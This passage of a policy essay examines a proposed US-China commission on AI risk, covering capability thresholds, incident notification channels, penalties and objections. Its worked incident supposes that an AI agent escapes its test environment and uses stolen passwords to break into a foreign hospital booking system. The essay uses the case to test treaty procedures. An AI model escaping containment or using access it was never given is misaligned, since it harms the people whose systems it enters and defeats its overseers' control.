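| 14 months | Longest uncontested schedule change under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 3 years | Reviews in Scher and colleagues' draft | 9 | 512 times |
| 5 years | ABM Treaty reviews | 15 | 32,768 times |

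The five-year figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. It implies that task length would grow from one hour to about 16 years of full-time work. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. But even if each doubling took eight months, tasks would become about 180 times longer between reviews held five years apart.

Meeting more often is only part of the answer, because better methods can make a fixed threshold out of date. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then have to fall to 2.5 × 10²³ after two years to remain equally strict. A threshold based on ability has the opposite problem of becoming too broad. A rule that covers every agent that can do a day's work may soon cover most office software.

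The members could fix thresholds in the treaty, which would give companies certainty, but the rule would soon become obsolete. They could let the commission adjust the thresholds, as the Montreal Protocol's parties do, but then either government could block a change. A third option is a schedule that lowers a computing limit every few months unless both governments agree to stop it. This would keep the rule from loosening during a deadlock, but it might tighten the limit even when the evidence no longer supported that. Daley also warns that a limit on training would miss the abilities some models now gain by computing for longer after training.

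Emergencies need a separate procedure. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a US government workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of an incident. Governments could exchange safety knowledge in monthly technical calls. For incident notification, each government would need someone on duty at all hours and the right to convene a session within a day or two.

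The existing US-China links are a poor basis for this. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the defence phone link require 48 hours' notice. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the channel and use it regularly, so that a call does not look like a political gesture.

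### If a government refuses to meet

Under New START, a government could refuse a session and face only complaints and countermeasures. Scher and colleagues propose much harsher consequences. Their council could call for sanctions or require a country to give up AI hardware, but it would act by consensus, so the United States or China could veto its own punishment. As a last resort, any party could sabotage or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence that someone was using them to build superintelligence. That might deter a small country, but threatening a nuclear power with an attack could start the war the agreement was supposed to help prevent.

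A list of smaller, automatic consequences would be more believable. If one government missed the deadline for a session, the other could publish its evidence, treat the incident as unexplained and stop sharing test results. For more serious breaches, Daley suggests stricter inspections and the loss of reciprocal market access. Losing market access would hurt more than losing test results, but a government might hesitate to impose it because it would also hurt that government's own companies.

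### A worked incident

Suppose two countries have a commission with a small joint staff. Each government has promised to explain any intrusion into the other's networks by an AI agent from its territory. Each also requires its companies to keep an agent off the internet during tests if it can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

A company in the first country tests an agent that can manage only six-hour tasks, so the isolation rule does not apply. The agent escapes from its test environment and uses stolen passwords to enter a hospital booking system in the second country.

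| Stage | Day | What happens | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 2 | The second government traces the intrusion to a data centre in the first country and asks for an explanation | It assumes the intrusion was an attack and retaliates without asking |
| Clarification | 7 | The first government says a company's test went wrong and supplies times and network addresses | The company's lawyers advise it to admit nothing, or officials fear revealing the agent's abilities |
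| Interim measures | 8 | The company suspends similar tests and saves its logs, and the second government agrees not to retaliate for 30 days | The company refuses because its competitors are still testing |
| Recorded understanding | 45 | The commissioners agree in writing that an intrusion counts even if the agent takes no data | Either capital withholds instructions |
| Revised threshold | 60 | The commissioners lower the limit from eight hours to four, with effect after 30 days unless either government objects | Companies persuade their government to object |

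Clarification is the most difficult stage. Matching logs from the hospital and the company would show which agent broke in, but not whether anyone told it to. A government that had ordered the attack could supply the same logs. The commission could ask companies to deposit a sealed description of each risky test beforehand, and its staff would open the description only after an incident. If it described a task unrelated to the attack, the claim of an accident would be more believable, although a government could prepare a false description.

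Delay would also do more harm than it did in the dispute over the Soviet launch-control silos. American analysts could wait for years because the silos' purpose became clearer as construction continued, whereas computer logs may disappear within weeks. Saving these logs is therefore the most urgent interim measure, and the agreement should require it as soon as a complaint arrives, before anyone accepts responsibility.

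The new threshold would take effect 90 days after the intrusion. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, the company's latest agent could by then complete tasks of about ten hours, so even the old limit would cover it. The four-hour limit would mainly affect cheaper and weaker agents, which many more companies use, and those companies could reasonably complain that the rule was too broad. The commissioners might achieve more by applying the rule only to agents with tools for breaking into computers, whatever the length of their tasks.

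### Would talks replace restraint?

A government could use the commission as an excuse to do nothing else. Officials could tell voters that experts were discussing the danger, and companies could argue that national rules should wait for an international agreement. Governments talked about a nuclear test ban for decades while they carried out more than a thousand tests.

The best reply is that each government already has an excuse. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A commission that compared how the United States and China test and restrict their models could show whether such claims were true. Members could also agree that the talks don't suspend national law, and set a date for deciding on a first limit. They might still miss that date, but the failure would be public.

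### Would it leak secrets?

Daley describes how fear of spying can defeat an agreement. Governments restrict what they share, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand better verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Companies may also resist verification. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol to the BWC because they feared losing trade secrets.

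Daley's remedy is monitoring that reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that lets the country check what information left its facilities. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a government's intelligence services. The objection is therefore strong against continuous monitoring of AI training but weaker against incident reports, because the victim already has much of the evidence and the other side can often answer with times, addresses and the purpose of a test.

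### Is it too early?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China talks to remain an exchange of technical practices, not a negotiation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel" as a more modest alternative to a joint body. There are good reasons for caution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that researchers have yet to examine many practical questions about verification in any detail. If officials write definitions now, they may choose the wrong ones, which would be hard to change once companies had adapted to them.

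Waiting is also risky, because governments would have to improvise during the first serious incident. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a mature system for reporting AI incidents, but they think work on a channel should start now because building it will take a long time. Institutions have also started before their rules were complete. The IAEA had been open for more than a decade when it adopted its standard agreement for NPT inspections.

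The governments could limit the damage from bad early definitions by giving the first agreement a two-year term. They would then have to renew it to keep it in force, and a government that had lost interest could end it by doing nothing, as with New START.
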